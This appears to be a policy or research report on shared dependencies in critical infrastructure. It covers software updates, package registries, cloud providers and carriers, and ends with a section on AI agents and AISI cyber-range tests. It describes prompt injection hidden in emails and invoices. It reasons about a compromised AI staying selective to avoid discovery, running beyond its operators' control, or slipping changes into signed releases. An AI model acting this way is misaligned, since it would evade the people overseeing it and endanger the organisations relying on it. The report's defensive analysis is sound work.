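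| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers received the update; intruders went further into about 110 | Mainly government and technology | Control, used for spying | One victim noticed; customers disconnected the software |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Fewer than 60 direct customers and 1,500 of their clients | Retail, schools, small businesses | Control, used to cause an outage | Kaseya and its customers shut down servers |
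| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Air travel, hospitals, television, banking | Outage only | CrowdStrike withdrew the file; staff repaired machines |

NotPetya was destructive malware that attackers put into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. A multinational with one small office in Ukraine could lose computers around the world, because its internal network connected them. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The attackers did not need to direct the malware once they had released it, and withdrawing the update could not help a company that was already infected.

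Kaseya, quoted by TechTarget, found that attackers had used the standard functions of its remote management tool to install ransomware, and found no evidence of changes to the tool's code. Kaseya said in a statement reproduced by Rapid7 (2021) that the attackers had directly reached the servers of fewer than 60 customers. Many of these customers were managed service providers, through which the attack reached up to 1,500 other businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its shops because their tills had stopped working.

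Kaseya (2021) says that it received the first warnings at about 2 p.m. on 2 July and acted within an hour. According to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, the company shut down the servers it ran for customers and advised other customers to shut down their own. It began restoring service on 11 July, so customers on the company's servers went without the tool for about nine days as a precaution. None of them is known to have suffered an intrusion. The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021) reports that the tool could have reached 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses. By Kaseya's count, the attack affected less than 0.2% of them, although outside experts suspected that the count was low.

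SolarWinds supplied software that large organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that nearly 18,000 customers received an update that intruders had altered. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then selected a much smaller group to spy on. Windows Central's *Sun starts to set on SolarWinds attack as White House scales back* reports that this group included at least nine federal agencies and 100 private organisations. These known victims make up about one in 165 of the customers that received the update.

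The figure of 18,000, often quoted as the number of organisations hacked, is better understood as the number the intruders might have entered. The update gave them an opening into each organisation that received it, but they still had to decide whether the opening was worth using and then work out what was on the network. The smaller figure counts only the intrusions that somebody found. House Oversight Democrats (2022) quote GAO's findings that six agencies lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks, and that the intruders might still have undiscovered access. Even if the true number of intrusions were ten times higher, about 94% of the recipients would have escaped further intrusion.

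A faulty update, not an intruder, caused the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends out small files describing new threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of these files made the software look for a 21st value where there were only 20, which crashed the computer. The company's tests missed the error because none of them used the 21st value. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was disrupted.

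CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of computers were online again by 29 July. The company has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more say over when they receive them. Before that, customers who ran an older version of the program for safety could still receive the newest threat files.

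The CrowdStrike accident gives a rough idea of how many organisations a hostile update could disable on the same day. It is weaker evidence of how much control an attacker could gain over their computers. CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data, not code, so someone able to send such files could not necessarily have run any program they chose.

### A satellite network and German wind turbines

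A supplier's control over its own equipment can also cause an outage in another sector. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the US company Viasat. According to Aerospace America, they reached the part of the network that Viasat used to manage it, then sent commands that disabled customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

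The German manufacturer Enercon used the network to monitor and control wind turbines, and it lost its remote connection to 5,800 of them. Halans' *Viasat Ukraine Case Study* puts their combined capacity at 11 gigawatts, roughly that of ten large nuclear reactors. Only the remote link failed, although The Record describes the turbines as malfunctioning. The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, as the Polish wind and solar farms did in 2025.

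The intruders had gained control of the modems but not the turbines. Enercon could tolerate the loss of service for a while, but over several weeks it would matter more, since a turbine stopped by a fault might have to wait for a technician to visit. Viasat says that the attack affected only one section of the network, which served consumers, and that most users noticed nothing. Some customers still waited weeks for their service to be restored, and Viasat sent out tens of thousands of replacement modems.

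### Package registries in 2025 and 2026

Software suppliers have suppliers of their own. Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. The largest registry is npm, which is owned by GitHub and hosts JavaScript packages, while PyPI hosts Python packages. A single program may depend on hundreds of packages, many of which its programmers never chose, because packages depend on other packages.

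GitHub says that npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. Most malicious packages do little harm because hardly anyone installs them. The serious incidents of the past 15 months involved altered versions of packages that were already popular.

| Incident | Scale | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | More than 500 npm packages | No overall figure |
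| LiteLLM, early 2026 | One PyPI package, over 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, early 2026 | One PyPI package | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Axios, 31 March 2026 | Two versions of one npm package | 2 hours 54 minutes for the first version |
| TanStack, 11 May 2026 | 84 versions of 42 npm packages | About 4.5 hours |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | More than 400 npm packages | Over 2 hours for some versions |

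Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop were worms, malware that spreads copies of itself without anyone directing it. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) credits quick action by GitHub staff and package developers with ending the Shai-Hulud outbreak. They removed the affected packages, and npm blocked new uploads containing the malware.

The ChainDrop npm worm spread faster. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) dates its start to 9:00 UTC on 4 August, and Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 altered versions in under four hours. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave a lower count of over 1,300 versions and put the packages' combined downloads at two billion a month. The download figure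 measures the packages' popularity, not how many computers received the worm.

Removing an altered package within a few hours is quick compared with the response to most intrusions, but installation is quicker. VentureBeat reports that the first computer was infected 89 seconds after the altered version of Axios appeared. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. The rest were set to use a specific version, so they did not receive the altered one.

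It took 79 minutes for someone to report the altered LiteLLM package and another 72 minutes for PyPI to isolate it. Outsiders noticed the problem with Axios after about 40 minutes, according to a timeline by the package's developer that Solar Designer (2026) reposted to a security mailing list. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) says that outsiders raised the alarm about that attack within about 20 minutes. It adds that this could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests, so more careful attackers might have had days before anyone noticed.

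Waiting before installing a new version would have prevented most of this. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. The wait can work without other users becoming victims first, because security companies scan new packages as they appear. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company was introducing a waiting period when the attack happened, and that the two employee devices affected did not have it yet. However, three days would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the altered update went unnoticed for months.

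Cutting off access to a registry can also disrupt legitimate work. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that on 19 May npm cancelled every token that could publish a package without a second login check. Some developers' automated releases failed until they replaced their tokens. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates after finding that the intruders had been able to reach them. It delayed fully revoking the old certificate for a month because immediate revocation could have blocked its Mac apps for people who had not updated.

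### Broad but shallow

Updates and remote management are arguably the widest coupling. They carry commands, and one supplier may serve thousands of organisations that have nothing else in common. Axios alone has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to Trend Micro, and the malware in its altered versions could run on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The usual reply is that intrusions of this type have been broad but shallow, because following them up in each organisation takes human labour. SolarWinds fits this well, and so does an attack on Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how automated malware stole credentials on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it thought were affected but missed one. Someone first used that credential 60 hours later, then copied the company's private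 code and demanded a ransom. The intruder did not reach the systems that serve the company's customers. OpenAI lost a limited number of credentials in the same attack and found no sign that anyone had used them.

The reply is weaker for NotPetya and Kaseya. Those attackers did the same thing to every machine, so they needed no separate plan for each victim, and they caused severe damage while learning little about the organisations they hit. The need for human labour has limited how many victims an intruder could spy on or steer much more than how many an intruder could disable. Differences between industrial plants have roughly the same effect.

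### When software does the follow-up

If a team of specialists needed one week to explore each of the 18,000 organisations that received the SolarWinds update, exploring them all would take about 350 years, so an intruder would have to be selective. AI agents could explore many organisations in parallel, limited only by computing power. Much of the work is reading files, identifying what a machine connects to and deciding what matters, which is close to what the AI did in the Monterrey intrusion.

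Automation would also leave defenders less time. Grafana Labs had two and a half days to find the credential it had missed and prevent the second theft. An AI agent could have tried that credential within minutes. At that speed, removing an altered package after three hours would protect people who had not yet installed it, but would be too late for many who had.

Other limits would remain, and the risk of discovery is probably the most important. One security company, FireEye, noticed an intrusion into its own systems, and its warning ended the SolarWinds operation against all the victims. If, for illustration, each organisation entered had a 1% chance of noticing and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 67% with 110 organisations and almost 100% with 1,000. A compromised AI that wanted to stay hidden would therefore have reason to remain selective even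 if it had unlimited labour. It would have much less reason if it expected to finish before anyone could respond.

The evidence so far is mostly about how attackers get into packages, not what they do afterwards. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's view that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, and AI agents have made their own attempts on open-source projects. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) argues that these worms became ordinary during the year. Unlike a worm, which repeats fixed steps, an AI agent could adapt to each organisation it reached.

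Defenders rely on human labour as well. At GitHub, a person confirms each suspected malicious package before the company acts, because even a 1% error rate would block hundreds of legitimate releases a day. Grafana Labs' clean-up took weeks and included scanning 1,200 code repositories. AI could speed up much of this work. PyPI already isolates some packages automatically when enough trusted people report them. It did so with Telnyx, although that package still took longer to isolate than LiteLLM. Acting quickly can also cause harm if defenders take steps in the wrong order. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised ChainDrop's victims to isolate and clean a machine before cancelling its credentials, because cancelling them first could trigger further damage.

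A compromised AI might not need to break into a supplier if the supplier already used it to write and release software. Its changes would carry a genuine signature, and a staged release would catch them only if they caused visible faults. The best protection is probably to separate the power to write a change from the power to publish it. GitHub now lets npm developers hold each new version until a person approves it using two-factor authentication. The setting is optional, and it helps only if that person examines the change first.

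## Cloud platforms and internet carriers used by many sectors

A software supplier can change the programs on its customers' computers. A cloud provider owns the computers its customers use, and an internet carrier owns the lines that lead to them. Power companies, banks and hospitals may use the same cloud provider and carrier without dealing with one another.

### How a cloud separates its customers

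Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing from large data centres, and several customers, or tenants, often use the same physical server. A program called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and prevents each from reading the others' memory. The provider's network delivers a tenant's internal traffic only to that tenant's machines. Permission checks prevent one tenant's administrators from starting, stopping or changing another's machines. Tenants also share some services, such as databases, and keeping their data separate depends on the service's software checking whose data it returns.

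An intruder who takes over one tenant's machine should therefore not gain control of anyone else's. This isolation is usually strong, but it depends on complicated software and settings, and an organisation that builds its own platform on a rented cloud must also keep its users separate from each other. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* that a frontier model found a weakness in the isolation between users of the institute's own cloud platform for under £150 in usage costs, and that its engineers then fixed it.

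The management plane creates the virtual machines and sets the boundaries between them, so those boundaries don't confine it. Whoever controlled it could stop tenants' machines, and might be able to copy their disks or change who can log in. Providers divide this power among many internal systems, so an intruder in one part would not necessarily control the rest. Some providers also let tenants encrypt data with keys that the provider's staff can't use.

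All tenants share two other services. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a machine. Routing determines where the networks that make up the internet send traffic for each block of addresses. Someone who controlled either could cut off a tenant or send its visitors elsewhere, but that alone would not let them log in to its machines.

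### Failures above the separation

Most of the large outages of the past 14 months began in these shared services. The table also includes a power failure at a Google data centre and the failure of a private network run for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Outage | Where it began | Duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Automated updates to DNS | About 14.5 hours | Banks, the UK tax authority, messaging apps |
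| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file used to detect bots | Nearly 6 hours | Websites, including ChatGPT, X and some public transport |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A job that removed unused routes | 6 hours | Customers using their own internet addresses |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | An underground power cable | About 6 hours | Banks, courts, hospitals, Royal Mail |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Servers that pass traffic to email | 23 hours 50 minutes | Governments, courts, hospitals, universities |
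| FAA, November 2026 | Routers in a private network | Nearly 5 hours | Air travel |

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage to two copies of a program that got out of step while updating DNS in northern Virginia and erased the address of a database that many other AWS services use. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but more than 80% of the outage came after that fix. By then, the system that launches virtual machines had lost contact with many physical servers, and it collapsed under the load of contacting them all again. Staff had no established procedure for this. A backlog of network settings followed, and then automatic health checks took working equipment out of service.

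Virtual machines that were already running kept working normally. But some customers in other parts of the world could not sign in to manage their machines, because the sign-in service relied on Virginia. AWS also explains that a physical server that had lost contact could not change the state of its virtual machines until contact resumed. A compromised AI on such a server would have kept running, and its operators might have been unable to stop it with their usual controls.

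Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. Roughly a fifth of websites use it. According to the company's account of its outage on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file its software uses to recognise automated visitors. The software crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. Cloudflare sent out a new version of the file every few minutes, so the fault quickly spread around the world. Good and bad versions alternated at first, and the engineers suspected an attack. They ended the failure by halting distribution and restoring an older file, and most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

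During the outage, which took their websites offline, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had also failed. This made it hard to switch their websites away from Cloudflare.

The February failure was simpler. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that an automated job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every route of a certain type. It withdrew about 1,100 address blocks before engineers reversed the change. Customers' machines could be working perfectly, but the rest of the internet no longer had a route to them.

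The London outage appears to have affected more sectors than either Cloudflare failure. A cable fault cut the main power supply to one of the region's three zones, and Haranas reports that Google also found a misconfigured industrial controller there. Banks and hospitals that still had electricity lost computing services because the power had failed at their cloud provider.

### The American outages of November 2026

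Four large organisations in the United States had serious technical failures between 12 and 16 November, which led to speculation about an AI attack. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that no evidence pointed to AI-assisted hacking and that the failures appeared unrelated. The American public submitted more outage reports that week than in any other week in a year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with the usual five.

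Microsoft's outage was the longest. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect, in place since July, made its gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary finding that more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, less than two hours after the outage began.

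Microsoft's network sent users from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too, much as load shifts between power lines in a blackout. Microsoft had divided its equipment into regional units to contain such failures, but a separate fault kept the divisions from working. The affected services included Defender and Intune, which many companies use to detect intruders and manage employees' devices. Such an outage could therefore make it harder for customers to contain an intruder, although how much service they lost varied by region and time.

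The FAA stopped departures across the country on 13 November. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that 17 of the agency's 22 centres for controlling aircraft between airports had unstable systems. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blames two incompatible types of router, which flooded the network with messages, and says that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit made the problem worse.

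That explanation is not settled. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says a device it supplied to the network worked exactly as configured, according to Burke's *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown* (2026). EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said investigators had made no final determination. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), but it began in a network that serves one sector.

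Less information is available about the other two. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks, and United Airlines cited a technology problem. AI may have contributed indirectly to some of these failures. Experts told Walker that organisations are hurrying to fix their software because AI can find weaknesses in it so quickly, and that hurried changes cause outages. Others doubted that AI played any part in the failures.

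### Reach without command

Like the CrowdStrike failure, these outages are better evidence of how many organisations depend on one supplier than of how many an intruder could control. Nobody is known to have gained control of a tenant's machines in any of them.

The number of organisations that lose service can also underestimate how many are exposed. AWS customers whose machines were already running during the October 2025 outage might have noticed very little, but someone who controlled the management plane could have reached those machines too. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 exposed mailboxes around the world without interrupting anyone's email.

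An intrusion into a major provider's management plane would be a better test, but so far no intruder is publicly known to have used one to command tenants' machines across many sectors. This may be because the providers defend these systems well. It could also be partly because a successful intruder would have good reason to stay quiet.

### Salt Typhoon and what a carrier can see

Governments have published more about intrusions into telecommunications carriers. They attribute a long espionage campaign to a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, often called Salt Typhoon, which is separate from Volt Typhoon. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that the intruders had stolen customers' call records from several carriers, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.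 The White House later said that nine American carriers had been breached. By August 2025 the FBI was saying that the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and had victims in 80 countries.

Carriers handle traffic for every sector, so the intruders were well placed to see who was communicating with whom and to read anything unencrypted. To command the systems that use the network, they would also have had to forge messages that those systems accepted. Encryption and proper checks on the sender prevent such forgery even if an attacker fully controls the carrier. Some older industrial equipment lacks these checks, so the protection depends on the customer.

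The intruders also gained some control through the carriers. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries warned in a joint advisory that the intruders had used compromised routers and trusted connections to enter other networks. Carriers often manage the router at a customer's premises, so an intruder who controls the carrier may also control that router, though not automatically the computers behind it. The agencies described spying and did not report that the group had operated any plant equipment.

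It is less clear whether all the intrusions have ended, or what ended those that did. Some carriers announced around the end of 2024 that their networks were secure. The later advisory warned that the intruders altered routers to keep long-term access. It advised victims to find every point of access before removing any, since a partial clean-up could alert the intruders.

### How concentrated are the providers?

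Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimates. Spending shows the size of the providers but not which critical services rely on them.

*Critical BGP Prefixes* (Kastanakis, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) traced about 82,000 internet names belonging to critical organisations in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Lithuania and Estonia to the networks that host them. About three quarters of the networks it classed as critical belonged to computing and internet companies, so utilities, banks and public bodies evidently rent much of their public internet presence from others. For every country, a substantial share of the address blocks appeared to be in the United States, although Sweden hosted more at home.

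On average, a network hosted 91 of the Dutch names, 29 of the Estonian ones and fewer than 4 of the Swiss ones. These figures are a poor basis for ranking countries, although Kastanakis and colleagues take them as a sign that Dutch and Estonian services are more centralised. The Dutch list was 87 times as long as the Swiss one, and a longer list would put more names on each network even if the two countries were equally centralised. The location data, from November 2024, is also approximate.

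The dependence on foreign networks is not new. NLnet Labs' *How "National" is the Dutch Critical IP Infrastructure?* describes a 2013 study which found that around half of the critical organisations examined would be cut off if only Dutch links worked. Both studies relied on public information and left out private connections. A provider that hosts a water company's website can change what the public reads there, but knowing who hosts the website reveals little about who can reach the company's pumps.

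### Is it safer to share a provider?

As with central logins, using a large provider is probably safer for most individual organisations. Kastanakis and colleagues list high availability and protection against attacks among the likely attractions of large providers, and size also helps against physical damage. When drone strikes hit AWS data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, customers could move their work to Amazon's other sites, which an organisation with a single server room could not have done.

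For society as a whole, moving to a shared provider can reduce the average number of intrusions but increase the risk of many at once. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations run their own computers, and each has a 5% chance of a serious intrusion in a given year. Moving to one provider reduces this to 1%, because some intrusions still result from customers' own mistakes, but adds a 0.5% yearly chance that someone takes over the management plane and reaches all 1,000. The expected number of intrusions falls from 50 a year to about 15. But if the original intrusions were independent, even 100 in one year would be extremely unlikely, whereas a takeover of the shared provider would expose all 1,000 organisations together about once in 200 years.

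The choice depends on whether 1,000 simultaneous intrusions do much more than 1,000 times the harm of one. For critical infrastructure, they probably do. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital uses the same provider and has lost its computers too.

Providers can reduce the largest failures by dividing their platforms into regions that do not rely on each other. The AWS outage stayed mostly in one region, while Microsoft's barriers failed. To contain an intruder, providers have to divide authority as well as equipment, because separate regions give little protection if one administrator account can control them all.

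Kastanakis and colleagues also suggest combining local hosting with an outside provider. This is a sensible precaution against outages such as the one in 2022, when Rogers customers without a second carrier lost service. It helps less against the spread of control, because keeping working copies of a system with two providers lets two management planes control it. The second copy helps most if the customer can run it without the first provider's logins and can shut down either copy independently.

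## AI agents: the access they are given and how far they have gone

Stored logins, automatic updates and rented computers linked organisations long before anyone installed an AI agent. An agent can have access to several of these links at once and choose which to use. It can act because its owner has connected it to other software, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions may mislead its readers but can't act.

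### What an agent adds to a network

Most agents work in a loop:

1. A person or another program gives the agent a task, such as ordering a spare part for a pump.
2. The AI model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, for example to search the stores database.
3. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request, usually with a machine credential that the owner has supplied.
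4. The program shows the model the result, and the model writes its next request.

This design works without exposing the credential to the model. The database receives a valid request that doesn't show whether an employee, a fixed script or an AI model initiated it. The credential is also the same kind of stored permission that the Drift and Klue intruders copied, so it can remain valid after the task it was meant for has ended.

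Agents reach other services through connectors, small programs that translate the model's requests into a form that email, billing or maintenance software accepts. Each connector may be harmless alone, but together they join services that had no link before. An agent with six connectors links 15 pairs of services, and something it reads in one service can affect what it does in any of the others.

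An AI agent can turn a link that carries only information into one that carries commands. An email from a supplier used to do nothing until a member of staff acted on it. If an agent reads the mailbox and can also place orders, an email's wording can lead to an order that nobody decided to place. In its public notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices and customer tickets. It advises companies to require a person's confirmation before any tool that reads outside material makes payments, alters records or changes settings. An attacker who steers an agent in this way doesn't have to steal its credential, because the agent uses the credential for them.

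Many agents can also run code, which is the hardest permission to define in advance. A program can do whatever its account and network connection allow, so an agent that runs code on an engineer's workstation has roughly the engineer's access. Developers therefore often confine the code to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The protection depends on what the sandbox can still reach, which may include a shared server that supplies it with software.

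### One model, many organisations

A power company, a bank and a hospital may all run agents on the same AI model. Thapa and colleagues regard this as an old supply-chain risk that AI increases, because many organisations depend on a few models.

Even if the bank's agent and the power company's agent use the same model, they normally have separate instructions, memories and credentials, so someone who hijacks one does not automatically gain control of the other. They do share weaknesses, so a misleading document that works on the first agent may well work on the second, but the attacker still has to get it in front of both.

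Control of the service that runs the model would be more serious. Each agent takes its next step from the model's latest answer, so someone who could alter the answers could steer agents at every customer without holding any customer's credentials. A hosted model resembles a management plane in this respect. An important difference is that customers limit what their agents can do, so an agent that can only read maintenance records can't open a valve even if the model's answer calls for it.

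A model might also act against its operators because of how its developer trained it, with no attacker involved. All its copies have the same training, so if one would misbehave in certain circumstances, the others probably would too. This would be a common-cause failure. As with software updates, a valid signature would not reveal the flaw.

A clear advantage of sharing a hosted model is that its developer can correct or withdraw it for everyone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack this advantage. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers who release such a model permanently lose the ability to monitor its users or take it back.

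### How much authority do operators grant?

There seems to be no public count of how many utilities have given an AI agent credentials for plant equipment, or how many require a person to approve its actions. AISI has studied what tasks agents perform by analysing 177,000 tools built for them. Those data show which tools programmers have made available, but not whether utilities such as water companies use any of them.

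In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to consider first whether AI suits the task, to keep people responsible for decisions and to have a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. This advice is sensible, but evidence of how many operators follow it is harder to find.

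There is also little research on who controls the outcome when AI is involved, or on how failures spread between systems. Of the 226 sources in Thapa and colleagues' review, 40 deal with the first topic and 23 with the second, while 157 deal with what AI enables attackers and defenders to do. Some sources count more than once. These figures count publications, not incidents, and Thapa and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the difficulty of observing such failures.

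Operators themselves may not know what access AI agents have been given. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use without approval, perhaps to diagnose a fault or write a script. They are mainly concerned that confidential data could leak. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to a work account could also give the agent that account's access, which would not appear in any inventory.

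Companies probably grant agents more authority over time. They buy agents to save labour, and approving each action uses some of the labour saved. Approval can also become a formality if one person has to check hundreds of requests a day. Companies have little reason to give an agent that summarises reports more than permission to read, but an agent that maintains software is of limited use unless it can change the software.

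### Tests on simulated networks

There is much better evidence of what an agent could do after getting into a network. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to test attackers or defenders. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack takes seven. The designers put weaknesses in both, so a complete attack is always possible.

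As of early 2026, no AI model had finished either range. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test. The best run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three.

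Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the company network in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. This is good evidence of rapid progress, since no model had got past the third of the industrial range's seven steps a few months before. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 26% to 88% for the company network and from 7% to 65% for the industrial range, and they overlap so much that the results are only weak evidence that the industrial range is harder.

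| Reported | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Seven models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Company network, 32 steps | None; best run completed 22 steps |
| Early 2026 | The same models | Industrial, 7 steps | None; best run completed 3 steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Company network, 32 steps | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Industrial, 7 steps | 3 of 10 |
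| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Company network, 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Company network, 32 steps | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had announced it as open-weight. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts its average progress on the range at step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished the range.

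In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if that gap held, an open-weight model could match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability. A full attempt on the company network cost about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

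AISI designed its newest range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in every completed run the first time AISI used it. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

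The five-hour run in Constantin's headline was the fastest. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A perfect score in 12 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but that would still be high for an attack that needs no human help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the range's design. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that such progress changes the risks for all organisations.

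### What the ranges leave out

On the two earlier ranges, the models began with access to the network. AISI meant Zero Energy to start differently, but a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but in effect started from a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test getting into the network separately from moving around inside it.

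This limit is important when estimating the risk from outside attackers, who would have to get in first. It matters less for a compromised AI that a company has installed itself, because it starts inside and usually has some credentials. The test may have been harder than the real situation for such an AI.

A more important limitation is that none of these ranges had a security team watching for intruders, and on the earlier ones setting off alarms carried no penalty. The tests therefore can't show whether an agent could stay hidden or keep its access after someone noticed it. One outside test suggests that staying hidden is a weaker skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model.

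Defenders would still have to be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was shorter than the time between the first misuse and revocation in the Exchange Online, Drift or Klue incidents. A security team that noticed an intrusion in the evening and discussed it the next morning could easily be too late. Zero Energy was smaller than real networks and had no cloud systems or real users. According to Thesis9, this gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

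Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, yet the model had a perfect record on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that the targets differed. Zero Energy followed many good security practices but may not have followed all of them, and the models started inside. AISI regards its result as a minimum, since passing a test doesn't show how much further a model could have gone.

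AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so its results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do with these models. The tests are more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, and to research systems inside AI companies, which may run without them.

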